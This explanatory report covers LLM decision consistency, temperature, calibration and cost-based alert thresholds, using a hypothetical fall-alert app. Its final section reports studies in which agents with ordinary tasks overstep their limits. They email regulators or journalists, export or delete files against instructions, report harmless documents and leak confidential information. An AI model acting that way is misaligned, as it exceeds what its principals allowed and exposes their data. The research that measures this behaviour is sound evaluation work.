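Much stronger models can also repeat their mistakes. Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of results from a statistical analysis of gene activity and asked them to select genes by stated rules. In one task, each model had to pick the top 20 from a group of borderline genes, and each returned the same list on all ten runs. Gemini's list was correct, GPT-5.2's had about five correct genes (an overlap score of 0.14), and Claude's had none. In another task, Claude returned 20 gene names per run that were not in the table.

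Mehta's agents were usually more accurate when their runs agreed, but on difficult questions their runs also often agreed on wrong answers. On the 36 hardest of the 200 questions, Mehta found 61 cases in which a model's runs were consistent, and the automatic scoring marked 52 of them wrong. About 30% of those 52 were scoring errors, such as rejecting a correct name written in a different form, which leaves about 36 real mistakes. The proportion is high partly because Mehta defined hard questions as those that the models mostly got wrong.

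*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) examined serious clinical mistakes by presenting the same situation in superficially different forms. Models that applied medical concepts more consistently across related prompts were also more likely to repeat the same mistake across versions. This link appeared across models, not within a single model. A model can therefore give consistent answers when a case is reworded and still be unreliable, because it misjudges every version.

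### The same case in different words

The companion app's developers can hold its instructions constant, but not the wording of its users' messages. Suppose two people are in equal danger after a fall. At T = 1, the model has a 60% chance of answering "yes" if the message is "I fell and I still feel dizzy" and a 40% chance if it is "took a tumble earlier, room won't stop spinning". The table shows how often two one-token decisions disagree.

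| Temperature | Same wording twice | One run with each wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 48% | 52% |
| 0.2 | 21% | 79% |
| Greedy | 0% | 100% |

Lowering the temperature makes the decision for each person more predictable, but it also makes it more likely that only one of them gets an alert, because the probability of an alert is above 50% with one wording and below 50% with the other. If the probabilities were 60% and 70%, lowering the temperature to 0.2 would reduce disagreement between the wordings from 46% to 13%.

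*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mechanism and measures it on a task close to a yes-or-no decision, in which models chose the better of two answers or declared a tie. The main temperature experiment used 40 items, 48 wordings of the instructions and both orders of the answers, with four runs of each combination. The researchers then split the chance that two verdicts disagree into parts caused by random sampling, wording and answer order.

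For Qwen3.6-27B, lowering the temperature from T = 1 to T = 0 cut the disagreement caused by sampling from 35.4 to 0.6 percentage points, but disagreement caused by wording rose from 1.1 to 5.4 points. Wording therefore replaced sampling as the larger source of disagreement. For Gemma4-31B, disagreement from sampling fell by 4.5 points and disagreement from wording rose by 1.4. Disagreement from wording also rose for both models in tests with 320 new items and with 24 new wordings.

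Lowering the temperature still made Qwen more consistent overall. Agreement between single verdicts under different wordings rose from 57% to 71%. But a developer who only repeats the same prompt at T = 0 would see less than 1% disagreement and might not suspect that changing the prompt produces 29%. (The order of the two answers may account for some of that.)

Taking a majority vote over many runs doesn't remove the effect of wording. Yagubyan gave two models two versions of the instructions for judging answers and ran each version 20 times per question. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. That is a small sample, and the versions differed in more than phrasing, because one also asked for a step-by-step evaluation.

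The gene study has a similar complication. Riasat's two prompts asked for a ranking of the same genes, but one put more emphasis on statistical significance and the other on effect size. Gemini's two lists shared only about three of 20 genes (an overlap of 0.08), while ChatGPT's shared about 17 and Claude's were identical. Each prompt gave highly stable results, so a developer who only repeated the same prompt would not have noticed that Gemini's list depended on the emphasis.

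### Advice in a simulated military crisis

Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) directly tested a temperature of 0.2 on a high-stakes decision in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*. They described a fictional confrontation between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait and asked models to advise the US president in a short paragraph. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all now outdated.

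In the main experiment, each model answered the same prompt 20 times at a temperature of 1.0, and the researchers compared all 190 pairs of answers. They did this 20 times per model. They measured similarity with BERTScore, which matches each token in one text with the most similar token in the other, taking context into account. Their inconsistency score is one minus that similarity, so identical texts score 0 and unrelated texts score about 1.

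To interpret the score, the researchers had a model alter a set of ordinary answers. The average score was 0.08 when the model replaced words with synonyms, 0.17 when it reordered sentences or clauses, and 0.37 when it changed the meaning but kept the structure. They took a score of 0.25 or more as a sign that two texts differ at least somewhat in meaning.

All five models exceeded that level at a temperature of 1.0. The researchers also tested the four OpenAI models at other temperatures, and these models' inconsistency fell steadily as the temperature fell. Even at 0.2, though, it was higher than they would expect from texts with the same meaning.

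They then set the temperature to 0 and reworded the prompt. They wrote two alternatives for each bullet point and combined them at random into 20 prompts with the same meaning. This produced about as much inconsistency as repeating the original prompt at a temperature of 0.2 for three of the four OpenAI models, and less for GPT-4. Changing the conflict, the country or the model's role had a larger effect, comparable to a temperature of 0.6 to 0.8 for most models.

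The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that equivalent rewordings can cause more inconsistency than temperature for most of the models. The detailed results support this only if prompts with a different conflict or role count as equivalent. The researchers also collected just one answer per reworded prompt, so some differences at temperature 0 could come from rounding on the server.

These scores can't show how often a yes-or-no decision would have flipped. Two answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.39, which is higher than the average for texts whose meaning had been changed on purpose. Yet the advice in both was to calm the situation by contacting the other side, though one also included a request for a ceasefire. In a GPT-4o pair that scored 0.65, the instruction to the ships was to pull back in one answer and to hold a defensive position in the other. If the decision were whether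 to withdraw, only the GPT-4o pair would be a flip.

Results for free-form advice may not show which model is most consistent with fixed options. GPT-4 was the least consistent model when it wrote its own advice, but it was among the most consistent when the models had to rank 19 possible actions, from a diplomatic visit to a full nuclear attack. Inconsistency also fell when the prompt moved on to a specific incident. The researchers attribute this to there being fewer reasonable responses, and a yes-or-no decision allows even fewer.

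### When every copy makes the same mistake

Suppose two versions of the companion app each miss 10% of people in danger on average. The first makes random errors, so everyone in danger has the same 10% chance of being missed. The second makes fixed decisions and may miss everyone who plays down their symptoms and asks the app not to bother anyone, if such people are a tenth of those in danger.

The difference appears when many similar cases arrive together. During a heatwave, 500 people might write that they feel dizzy but think they're probably just tired. The version with random errors misses about 50 of them. If the fixed version misjudges that kind of message, it misses all 500, because every copy of the app makes the same decision.

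Researchers call the use of one algorithm for all decisions of a certain type "algorithmic monoculture". *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal theory to a 2021 paper by Kleinberg and Raghavan. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organisation that uses it and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent evaluators would. The concern, as *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises it, is that several organisations using the same model will make perfectly correlated errors. A family that installs a second alert app as a backup would gain little if both apps ran the same model with similar instructions.

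*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether monoculture raises the risk that the same people are shut out everywhere, and gives arguments on both sides about how it affects people's control over their outcomes. That debate is mostly about areas such as hiring and lending, where a rejected applicant can try somewhere else, but someone who has fallen may have only one app and little time.

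Raising the temperature is a poor way to avoid shared errors, because every copy still uses the same scores. Some of the 500 people in the heatwave would get an alert by chance, but so would the same share of people whose harmless messages got the same scores. If the app should alert someone at that level of danger, lowering the sending threshold would trigger an alert for all 500.

Random errors also mean that people in the same situation get different treatment. Pinhanez and colleagues point out that in many countries, giving customers different answers to identical questions counts as deception or discrimination. A consistent error is also easier to find and correct. One test reveals it, provided the developers think of a message that triggers it, and a correction reaches every copy of the agent. An error that occurs on 10% of runs has a 35% chance of not appearing in ten tests.

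### Does a fixed answer hide unsafe behaviour?

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) respond directly to Thinking Machines Lab's work on batch-invariant servers and argue against making fixed outputs the standard. In their view, a language model is a distribution over possible answers, and a single fixed answer gives little information about the rest. A safety test that checks only the greedy answer can therefore miss harmful answers that are less likely.

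As with the hourly checks, small chances add up over many samples. If each sample has a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer, the chance of at least one in 16 samples is about 15%. But the measured risk in a greedy test is zero if the most likely answer is harmless.

The paper compares greedy answers with sets of eight samples on prompts designed to elicit harmful content. A prompt counts as a failure if any of the eight samples is harmful.

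| Model | Failures, greedy answer | Failures, eight samples | Share of the eight-sample risk that greedy testing misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60% | 75% | 20% |
| Mistral 7B | 30% | 55% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 32% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 3% | 28% | 89% |

These numbers are better read as an illustration of how small chances add up than as measurements. According to the table's caption, the pattern comes from "our simulations", and the values in another results table are also captioned as simulated. If the numbers were measurements, they would be worrying, because the models that look safest in a greedy test have the largest share of hidden risk. Larsen's study is stronger evidence that such hidden behaviour exists, since Larsen recorded real models refusing a request on some runs and complying on others.

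The comparison also gives sampling eight chances to fail and greedy decoding only one. This makes sense for a chatbot whose users can regenerate answers. But an agent that decides once gets a single decision, and the comparison doesn't show that one sampled decision is more dangerous than one greedy decision. The paper's reasoning results have a similar problem, because a question counts as solved if any of 16 attempts is right, and an agent deciding whether to send an alert has no answer key for picking the right attempt.

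One reply is that developers can sample widely during testing and still use fixed decisions in the finished product. Joshi and colleagues accept much of this. They recommend separating how a system serves its users from how developers evaluate and monitor it, and they consider exact repeatability essential for some audits and for checking that an update hasn't broken anything.

The reply works well for a conversation the model has already seen. If the app's one-token answer is "yes" with 30% probability at T = 1, the app never sends an alert for that exact text under truly deterministic greedy decoding. Sampling during testing is still useful because it identifies this conversation as one where a small change in wording could reverse the decision.

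The test works less well for new conversations, and almost every conversation the app reads will be new. Running one message 100 times shows how the model's answers to that message vary, but not how the model would answer someone who describes the same fall differently. The test therefore needs many wordings as well as many runs, and Joshi and colleagues recommend testing with paraphrases.

Sampling at T = 1 can also mislead developers about what the deployed agent will do, as in the earlier example with three lines of reasoning. They therefore have to test the agent with its final settings too, even if they found nothing alarming at T = 1.

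Fixed decisions can both hinder and help deliberate misuse. For example, someone might try to make the app send a needless alert to frighten a relative. With sampling, a message that works on only 5% of runs has a 64% chance of working at least once in 20 tries. With fixed decisions, if the answer to that message is "no", repeating it achieves nothing and the person has to find another wording, but a wording that works once will work every time.

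## When should the agent send, and can temperature set that point?

The agent should send a message when staying silent would do more harm on average than sending. That depends on how likely the danger is and how bad each kind of mistake would be, and temperature affects neither. For the companion app, sending may be better once the chance of danger reaches 5%. But at any temperature, a model that answers yes or no goes from mostly "no" to mostly "yes" when its probability of yes passes 50%.

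### The sending threshold

Let p be the probability that the user is in real danger, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed alert. If the app sends the alert, it makes a mistake only when there is no danger, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. If it stays silent, the expected cost is pM. Sending is cheaper when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

The right-hand side is the sending threshold. A needless text might embarrass the user and lead the contact to make an unnecessary phone call, while a missed alert might leave someone with a head injury alone overnight. If the developers judge the missed alert to be 20 times as bad, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. The threshold depends only on this ratio, so they don't need to put a monetary value on either harm. It is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, 17% at a ratio of 5, and 1% at a ratio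 of 100.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) is the standard treatment of this rule in machine learning. It can be right to act as if something is true when it probably isn't. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate. Standard learning methods aim to get the most answers right, which amounts to a threshold of 50%. The idea is older in medicine, where Liu and colleagues trace it to papers from 1959 and 1980.

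Elkan also warns against measuring the harm from the two errors against different baselines. M is how much worse things turn out if the app stays silent than if it sends, not the total harm from the fall. If the contact is abroad and won't see the text until morning, the alert changes little, so M is small and the threshold is higher, even though the user is in just as much danger. The harm can also differ from case to case, as it does for a bank that loses the full amount of each fraudulent payment it approves. The app could use a lower threshold for users on blood thinners, because an untreated head injury would do them more harm.

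*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies the rule to computer security alerts, counting a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm. The rule then gives a threshold of 9.1%. For two conventional classifiers with calibrated probabilities, this was close to the threshold with the lowest measured error under that weighting.

### Why temperature cannot move it

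Greedy decoding switches from "no" to "yes" at 50%, where the logit gap is zero. Sampling keeps the switch centered on that point but makes it slightly gradual at T = 0.2 and more gradual at T = 1.

Suppose a conversation has a 10% chance of danger and the model gives "yes" a 10% probability. If missing a danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm (M = 20F), the app should send the alert on every run. But it sends the alert on 10% of runs at T = 1, almost never at T = 0.2, and on 25% of runs at T = 2. Raising the temperature further moves the share closer to 50% but never above it.

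Under greedy decoding, adding the natural logarithm of M/F to the score of "yes" does move the switching point to the sending threshold. When M is 20 times F, the added constant is about 3.0, and "yes" and "no" have equal scores when the original probability of "yes" is 4.8%. Developers can do this with a logit bias on models that accept one, as long as they add it to every spelling of "yes". The method also requires the model's probability of "yes" to match the real chance of danger, which it often doesn't.

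The cost of using temperature instead is easy to calculate. Suppose the danger is 30%, F = 1, M = 20, and the model's chance of saying yes at T = 1 is also 30%. Always sending costs 0.7 on average and always staying silent costs 6.0. If the app sends on a share s of runs, the expected cost is

0.7s + 6.0(1 − s)

Greedy decoding never sends, so its expected loss is 6.0. At T = 0.2, the app sends on 1.4% of runs, and the expected loss is about 5.9. At T = 1, it sends on 30% of runs, and the expected loss is about 4.4. The threshold rule always sends, because the 30% probability is above the 4.8% threshold, and its expected loss is 0.7.

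The ranking changes when a false alarm is the worse mistake. If an agent can report customers to the police for fraud, a false report could seriously harm an innocent person, while a later check would probably catch a fraud that the agent missed. With F = 5 and M = 1, the threshold is 83%.

| Decision rule | Alert, 30% chance of danger | Police report, 30% chance of fraud | Police report, 60% chance of fraud |
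|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 6.00 | 0.30 | 2.00 |
| T = 0.2 | 5.92 | 0.35 | 1.84 |
| T = 1 | 4.41 | 1.26 | 1.44 |
| Sending threshold | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

At a 30% chance of fraud, greedy decoding does as well as the threshold rule, while sampling at T = 1 has four times the expected loss. At 60%, an agent using greedy decoding always sends the report, which is the wrong choice. Sampling at T = 1 has a lower expected loss in that case because the agent sometimes, by chance, does not send it.

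The expected harm from a random decision is an average of the expected harms from sending and staying silent, so it can't be lower than the smaller of the two. If developers find that a higher temperature reduces harm, their agent is probably switching between silence and sending at the wrong point, and they should move that point instead of adding randomness.

### Three ways to get a probability

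To use the threshold, the app must estimate the danger. It can read the model's token probabilities, ask the model for a number, or run the model several times and count the yes answers. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of all three on science and maths questions, using 685,000 responses from up to 20 open models.

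Token probabilities require almost no extra computation, since the model already calculates them. But many models trained to follow instructions put nearly all the probability on one answer, whether or not it was right. Mistral's models were an exception. If the companion app's model assigns "yes" a probability of either 0.1% or 99.9% in almost every conversation, a threshold of 4.8% leads to practically the same decisions as one of 50%.

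Reasoning models varied by provider. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral converged on one answer early and ended up with the same extreme probabilities. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 generated several possible answers in their reasoning, and their probabilities stayed more spread out. Developers also have to use the probabilities from before temperature scaling, because T = 0.2 turns a 5% chance of yes, which is just above the threshold, into 0.00004%.

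Asking for a confidence number works with any model, including hosted ones that don't reveal token probabilities. However, Müller and colleagues found that models mostly gave a few high values. These values had no correlation with accuracy for instruction-tuned models, and reasoning models did only slightly better. Using so few values is a particular problem near a low threshold. If the model answers "no" with 95% confidence, the implied chance of danger is 5%, so the app should send the alert anyway. At 99% confidence, the implied chance is 1%, so the app should stay silent. The decision could depend on which of these two habitual values the model gives.

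A model's stated confidence may also fail to reflect information that the model has. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal activity contains well-calibrated information about whether an answer is right, but that the pattern associated with stated confidence is almost unrelated to this information. The cosine similarity between the two was below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) argues that stated confidence is more closely related to whether a model will stick to its answer than to whether the answer is right.

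The third method uses the share of runs that answer yes as the estimate. Of the four measures in Müller and colleagues' main comparison, only agreement between repeated answers was well calibrated. This method can't reveal mistakes that the model repeats on every run, and it is imprecise near a low threshold. If the chance of yes is 5%, ten runs will all answer no about 60% of the time.

*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) gives a more favourable view of stated confidence. The study tested three open reasoning models on 17 sets of questions and measured how often a right answer got a higher confidence score than a wrong one. Random confidence scores would give 50%. The results below cover all subjects except maths.

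| Method | Science and engineering | Humanities |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one run | 73.8% | 68.5% |
| Agreement, two runs | 66.6% | 63.3% |
| Agreement, eight runs | 75.5% | 71.3% |
| Average of the two measures, two runs | 80.2% | 74.9% |

Del and colleagues found that averaging stated confidence and agreement over two runs worked better than using either one alone over eight. Law questions, probably the closest to a judgment call about a fall, gave the weakest results in the humanities group, with 65.4% for the combined measure over two runs. The conflict with Müller and colleagues arises partly because the two studies measured different things. Del and colleagues looked only at ranking, because they expected the scores themselves to be inaccurate. Even a score that ranks conversations well can't be compared with 4.8% until someone works out what probability each value represents.

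### Why counting answers needs a temperature near 1

Repeated runs are informative only if the temperature lets the less likely answer appear. Suppose the app runs the model ten times and sends an alert if any run returns yes. If each run has a 30% chance of yes at T = 1, the app sends an alert 97% of the time. At T = 0.2, the chance per run falls to 1.4%, and the app sends an alert only about 13% of the time. With F = 1 and M = 20, the expected loss is about 0.85 at T = 1 and 5.3 at T = 0.2.

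The "any yes" rule is a rough substitute for a sending threshold. With ten runs at T = 1, the app becomes more likely to send than not once the chance of yes per run passes 6.7%. With 14 runs, it does so at 4.8%, the threshold for M = 20F. With ten runs at T = 0.2, it does so only when the chance of yes at T = 1 would be above 37%, so a developer who adopts the rule but leaves the temperature at 0.2 gets something much closer to an ordinary yes-or-no answer. The rule is still random near the threshold. With ten runs at T = 1, it also sends needless alerts in about 10% of harmless conversations where the chance of yes per run is 1%.

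*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) also notes that sampling at a low temperature underestimates uncertainty. Its measure, which tracks how uncertainty changes during the reasoning, separated right from wrong answers about as well at a temperature of 0.3 as at 0.7. So low-temperature samples may still help rank cases, but developers can't treat the share of yeses as a probability.

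### What majority voting does

Majority voting also uses repeated runs, but it pushes the agent towards answering yes whenever the probability of yes in a single run is above 50%. If each run has a 0.6 probability of yes, the majority answer is yes with a probability of 0.68 over five runs and 0.75 over eleven. When the answer is a single token, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 raises the same 0.6 to 0.88, which would take roughly 35 votes at T = 1 to match.

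For the conversation with a 30% chance of danger, majority voting raises the expected loss from 4.4 for a single run to 5.1 over five runs and 5.6 over eleven. The majority answer is yes 16% of the time over five runs and 8% over eleven. More votes bring the result closer to greedy decoding, which has an expected loss of 6.0.

Voting helps when the model is usually right and the two mistakes cost about the same. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), model judges agreed with people more often when the researchers took the majority of three runs instead of using a single run. Turning off sampling lowered that agreement. But *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) points out that with only two possible answers, the majority is right only if more than half the runs are. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting lowered small models' accuracy on most of the hard science problems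 it tested, because when the most likely answer is wrong, extra votes only reinforce it. In Mehta's agent experiments, setting aside the questions on which runs disagreed worked better than voting on them.

Voting can account for the relative harm of missed and false alerts if it doesn't require a majority. The app could run the model 20 times at T = 1 and send an alert if even one run returns yes, since one in 20 is 5%, just above the 4.8% threshold. This is the "any yes" rule again, and it takes 20 model calls per decision.

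### How well calibrated are current models?

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) measured calibration with 287 yes-or-no questions about real events, such as whether a growth figure would beat the previous one. The agents could search only for information published before 1 July 2026. The researchers grouped the forecasts by probability and compared each group's average forecast with how often the events happened. The average gap was 5.8 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 11.0 for Claude Opus 5.5, although the two were almost equally accurate.

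Even the smaller error is larger than the 4.8% threshold. It is an average over all probabilities, so the error near 5% could be smaller or larger, and forecasting economic data is not much like reading a conversation about a fall. Still, developers can't assume that a strong model's "5%" is precise enough to use without correction.

Calibration can be much worse when models predict their own success. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. The model's average estimate for the 87 problems that counted was 61.7%, but it solved only 9 of them (10.3%). Selecting only problems with high estimates probably widened the gap, because it favours overestimates. The ranking was still informative, as the model solved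 2 of the 42 problems it rated between 50% and 59%, but 3 of the 8 it rated between 80% and 89%.

If a model ranks cases well but its numbers are wrong, developers can correct the numbers. For one type of classifier with this problem, Elkan recommends finding the cut-off from data. The companion app's developers could collect conversations with known outcomes and look for the score above which about 4.8% of users were in danger. A separate program can also learn the correction. *Pinocchio* (2026) trained one to flag likely errors. The program scored 0.867 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the models' stated confidence scored 0.576.

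The correction also depends on how common danger is among the cases used to make it. Suppose half of the test conversations involve real danger, but only 1% of the app's actual conversations do. Elkan shows how to convert a probability from one setting to the other, provided that dangerous and harmless conversations each look the same in both. Here, the conversion divides the odds by 99. A score that corresponds to a 30% chance of danger in the test set then corresponds to about 0.4% in use, well below the threshold. The app should send only if the score corresponds to more than about 83% in the test set. Without this conversion, the app would send many false alarms, even if the model had looked perfectly calibrated on the test set.

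### Can the model weigh the costs itself?

Developers could also state in the prompt how bad each kind of error would be and let the model decide. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, tested this on written descriptions of patients, some of whom needed emergency care. An earlier study had found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, referred only about 48% of clear emergencies and wrongly referred about 10% of the other cases. Yet the models in the new study, including the one reportedly behind the service, gave a random emergency a higher probability of needing emergency care than a random non-emergency at least 95% of the time. The service apparently missed many emergencies because of where it set its threshold for referral.

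When the prompt described a missed emergency as five or ten times as bad as a needless referral, GPT-5-mini referred roughly 50% more of the emergencies without raising more false alarms. Lowering the threshold alone would normally raise more false alarms, so something else must also have improved. The researchers acknowledge that the threshold doesn't explain the whole gap and that they couldn't reproduce the original service.

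They also used each model's probabilities and decisions to infer how it weighed the two mistakes. When the prompt gave no costs, the weighting varied widely between models and even between reasoning settings of the same model. When the prompt gave costs, GPT-5.4's weighting followed them closely. Claude Fable 5 adjusted its weighting in the right direction but not far enough, especially at extreme cost ratios. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek's models hardly adjusted theirs when they had little or no time to reason.

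Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, let an earlier group of models answer questions or abstain, and varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 times the reward for a right one. The models answered nearly every question at every penalty. Declining to answer an exam question differs from referring a patient, however, and may go against a model's training more.

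The researchers then applied the correct threshold outside the model, using the model's stated confidence. On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the results of all ten models. For GPT-5-mini, the average score rose from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But the models were overconfident, and all ten still did worse than if they had never answered, which would have scored zero.

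Mentioning the stakes can also distort a model's probability estimate. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) asked six small models for a probability, then gave them the same facts and told them how bad each mistake would be. The models often changed their estimates and chose actions that didn't follow from the estimates they had just given. Further training reduced both problems. For the companion app, a simpler precaution is to ask for the probability in a prompt that doesn't mention the stakes, and let ordinary code compare the answer with the threshold.

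### When models act and when they ask a human

Besides deciding yes or no, an agent may be able to pass the case to a person. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) studied this choice in eight models from four families. The models predicted human decisions or preferences, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, a lender would approve a loan, or readers would call a comment toxic, or which of two films someone would prefer. Each model then chose between acting on its prediction and escalating to a person. In most tests, the prompt included the accuracy of a simple rule for that kind of case, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan.

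Their threshold applies to the probability that the model's prediction is correct, whichever way the prediction goes, while the sending threshold applies to the probability of danger. If escalating to a human has a loss of c and a wrong action has a loss of w, the agent should act when its chance of being right is at least 1 − c/w, which is 75% when w is four times c. Suppose the companion app's model predicts "no danger" with a 90% chance of being right. The app should stay silent under their rule, but it should send the alert under the sending threshold, because a 10% chance of danger is above 4.8%. The two rules give different answers because theirs assigns the same loss to a false alarm and a missed alert.

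An app can combine a sending threshold with human review. Suppose a false alarm carries a loss of 1, a missed alert 20 and a human review 0.5, and the reviewer is always right. The app should then stay silent below a 2.5% chance of danger, ask for a review between 2.5% and 50%, and send the alert without review above 50%.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated each model's threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time, by fitting a straight line to its escalation rates. The thresholds ranged from about 53% for GPT-5-mini to more than 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold above 100% means that, according to the line, the model would escalate most cases even if its predictions were always right. Model size did not predict the threshold. GPT-5-nano, which is smaller than GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91%. Switching from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5-nano could therefore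 turn an agent that rarely asks for help into one that often does, even with the same prompt and temperature.

The researchers removed the accuracy figure from the prompt and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%). Much of the error disappeared when the estimates were averaged across types of case. GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80%, close to its real accuracy of 78%, but for individual types of case it ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

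They then tried to correct two models' decisions for a setting where a wrong action is four times as bad as escalating. The table shows how often each model made the better choice between acting and escalating.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

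Stating the costs barely improved Qwen's decisions unless the model could also reason about them. The reasoning runs covered only 50 cases per condition, compared with 250 for the others, so small differences are unreliable, but the gains from combining stated costs with reasoning are large.

Fine-tuning worked even better. The researchers trained Qwen on worked examples showing how to take the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost of an error, and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model made the better choice in 98% to 100% of cases, including those from the film task, which it had not seen in training.

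That task is mostly arithmetic because the prompt supplies the probability. When the researchers removed the accuracy figure, the share of better choices fell to about 84% on the two tasks they checked. The model still calculated correctly, but it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. At a cost ratio of 4, where the threshold is 75% and the exact accuracy matters most, it made the better choice only 48% to 68% of the time.

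## How can the chance of an unwanted message be measured before deployment?

Developers can measure the chance of an unwanted message by running the agent several times on each of many realistic cases, with the settings it will have in deployment, and counting the unwanted messages. The count is easy to misread because an agent that is erratic on every case can produce the same percentage as one that is consistently wrong on some cases. Also, an agent that sends no unwanted messages in the test could still send a thousand of them once deployed.

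The best-studied unwanted messages are reports of suspected wrongdoing. Researchers call it whistleblowing when an agent with an ordinary task, such as summarizing company documents, finds signs of fraud and emails a regulator or a newspaper without being asked.

### Reports nobody asked for

*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* tested agents in staged misconduct scenarios and found that whistleblowing rates varied widely between model families. A system prompt that nudged the agent to act morally raised the rate substantially. A more complex task lowered it, as did extra tools and a detailed workflow, which gave the agent more obvious alternatives to contacting the authorities. A simple test with one email tool may therefore overstate how often the deployed agent will send a message.

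Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduces a tool for automated testing. In its tests, agents were much more likely to contact outsiders about wrongdoing when they worked autonomously towards a goal that conflicted with it. Agents that expected to report back to a human user typically just told the user. Some models tried to report conduct that the test documents explicitly described as harmless, such as releasing clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suspects that models partly respond to the way a story is told, so a good test needs harmless cases that look suspicious.

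*ToolAlignBench* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) deliberately included harmless cases. A model wrote its 128 scenarios, which covered 16 fields. In half of them, confidential documents revealed wrongdoing, and in the other half, documents in the same format showed nothing wrong. Twelve models had to summarize the documents and write an internal log, five times per scenario. A run counted as an override of the agent's instructions if the agent took a forbidden action, such as exporting, deleting or changing files, or emailed an outside party, such as a regulator or journalist. The table shows five of the models. Its last column is calculated from the paper's other figures, given that half of the runs used harmless documents.

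| Model | Any override, all runs | Outside contact, wrongdoing | Outside contact, harmless documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 47.7% | 27.5% | 1.3% |
| Qwen Coder 32B | 47.3% | 7.2% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.2% | 17.5% | 3.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 43.4% | 43.4% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0% |

Mistral had the highest override rate, 47.7%, but contacted outsiders in only 14.4% of its runs, so the override rate does not measure whistleblowing. Qwen contacted outsiders in 23 runs where the documents showed wrongdoing and 17 where they were harmless, so it hardly distinguished between the two. Gemma distinguished better, but in a company where wrongdoing is rare, most of its outside contacts would still be false alarms. If one set of documents in 100 revealed wrongdoing, only about one in 22 of Gemma's outside contacts would concern a real case.

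SnitchBench, an informal test by the developer Theo Browne, uses a single case in which a fictional drug company hides deaths in a clinical trial. Neowin's *Grok 4 will always snitch on you and email the feds* (2025) reports that Browne ran each model 20 times with each combination of two prompts and two sets of tools. With a command line and the milder prompt, Grok 4 contacted the government in 17 of 20 runs and the media in 9. When the prompt also included an instruction to act boldly in service of its values, Grok 4 contacted both in every run.

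*How often do LLMs snitch?* (Willison, 2025) summarizes Browne's first results for the bolder prompt with an email tool. Claude Opus 4 and three other models contacted the government in every run, and o4-mini did so in just over a quarter. Willison then ran a slightly different version once per model, and o4-mini emailed only the company's own compliance and legal staff. If o4-mini contacts the government in about a quarter of runs, a single run will miss this behaviour about three times in four. Willison regards the exercise as play-acting because the prompt practically asks for the behaviour.

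Twenty runs are also few. Seventeen reports in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 64% and 95%, and even 20 out of 20 with a rate as low as 84%. (These are 95% confidence intervals, calculated with Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small samples.)

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) also used 20 runs per model. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company finds evidence that the company is publishing a misleading safety result. Claude Opus 4.7 sent confidential information outside the company, or tried to, in 3 of 20 runs. Six other models each did so once, and six never did. The intervals for these rates overlap heavily, at 5% to 36% for 3 of 20 runs, 1% to 24% for 1 of 20 and 0% to 16% for 0 of 20. Lynch and colleagues conclude that 20 runs are enough to show that a behaviour recurs but not to rank models.

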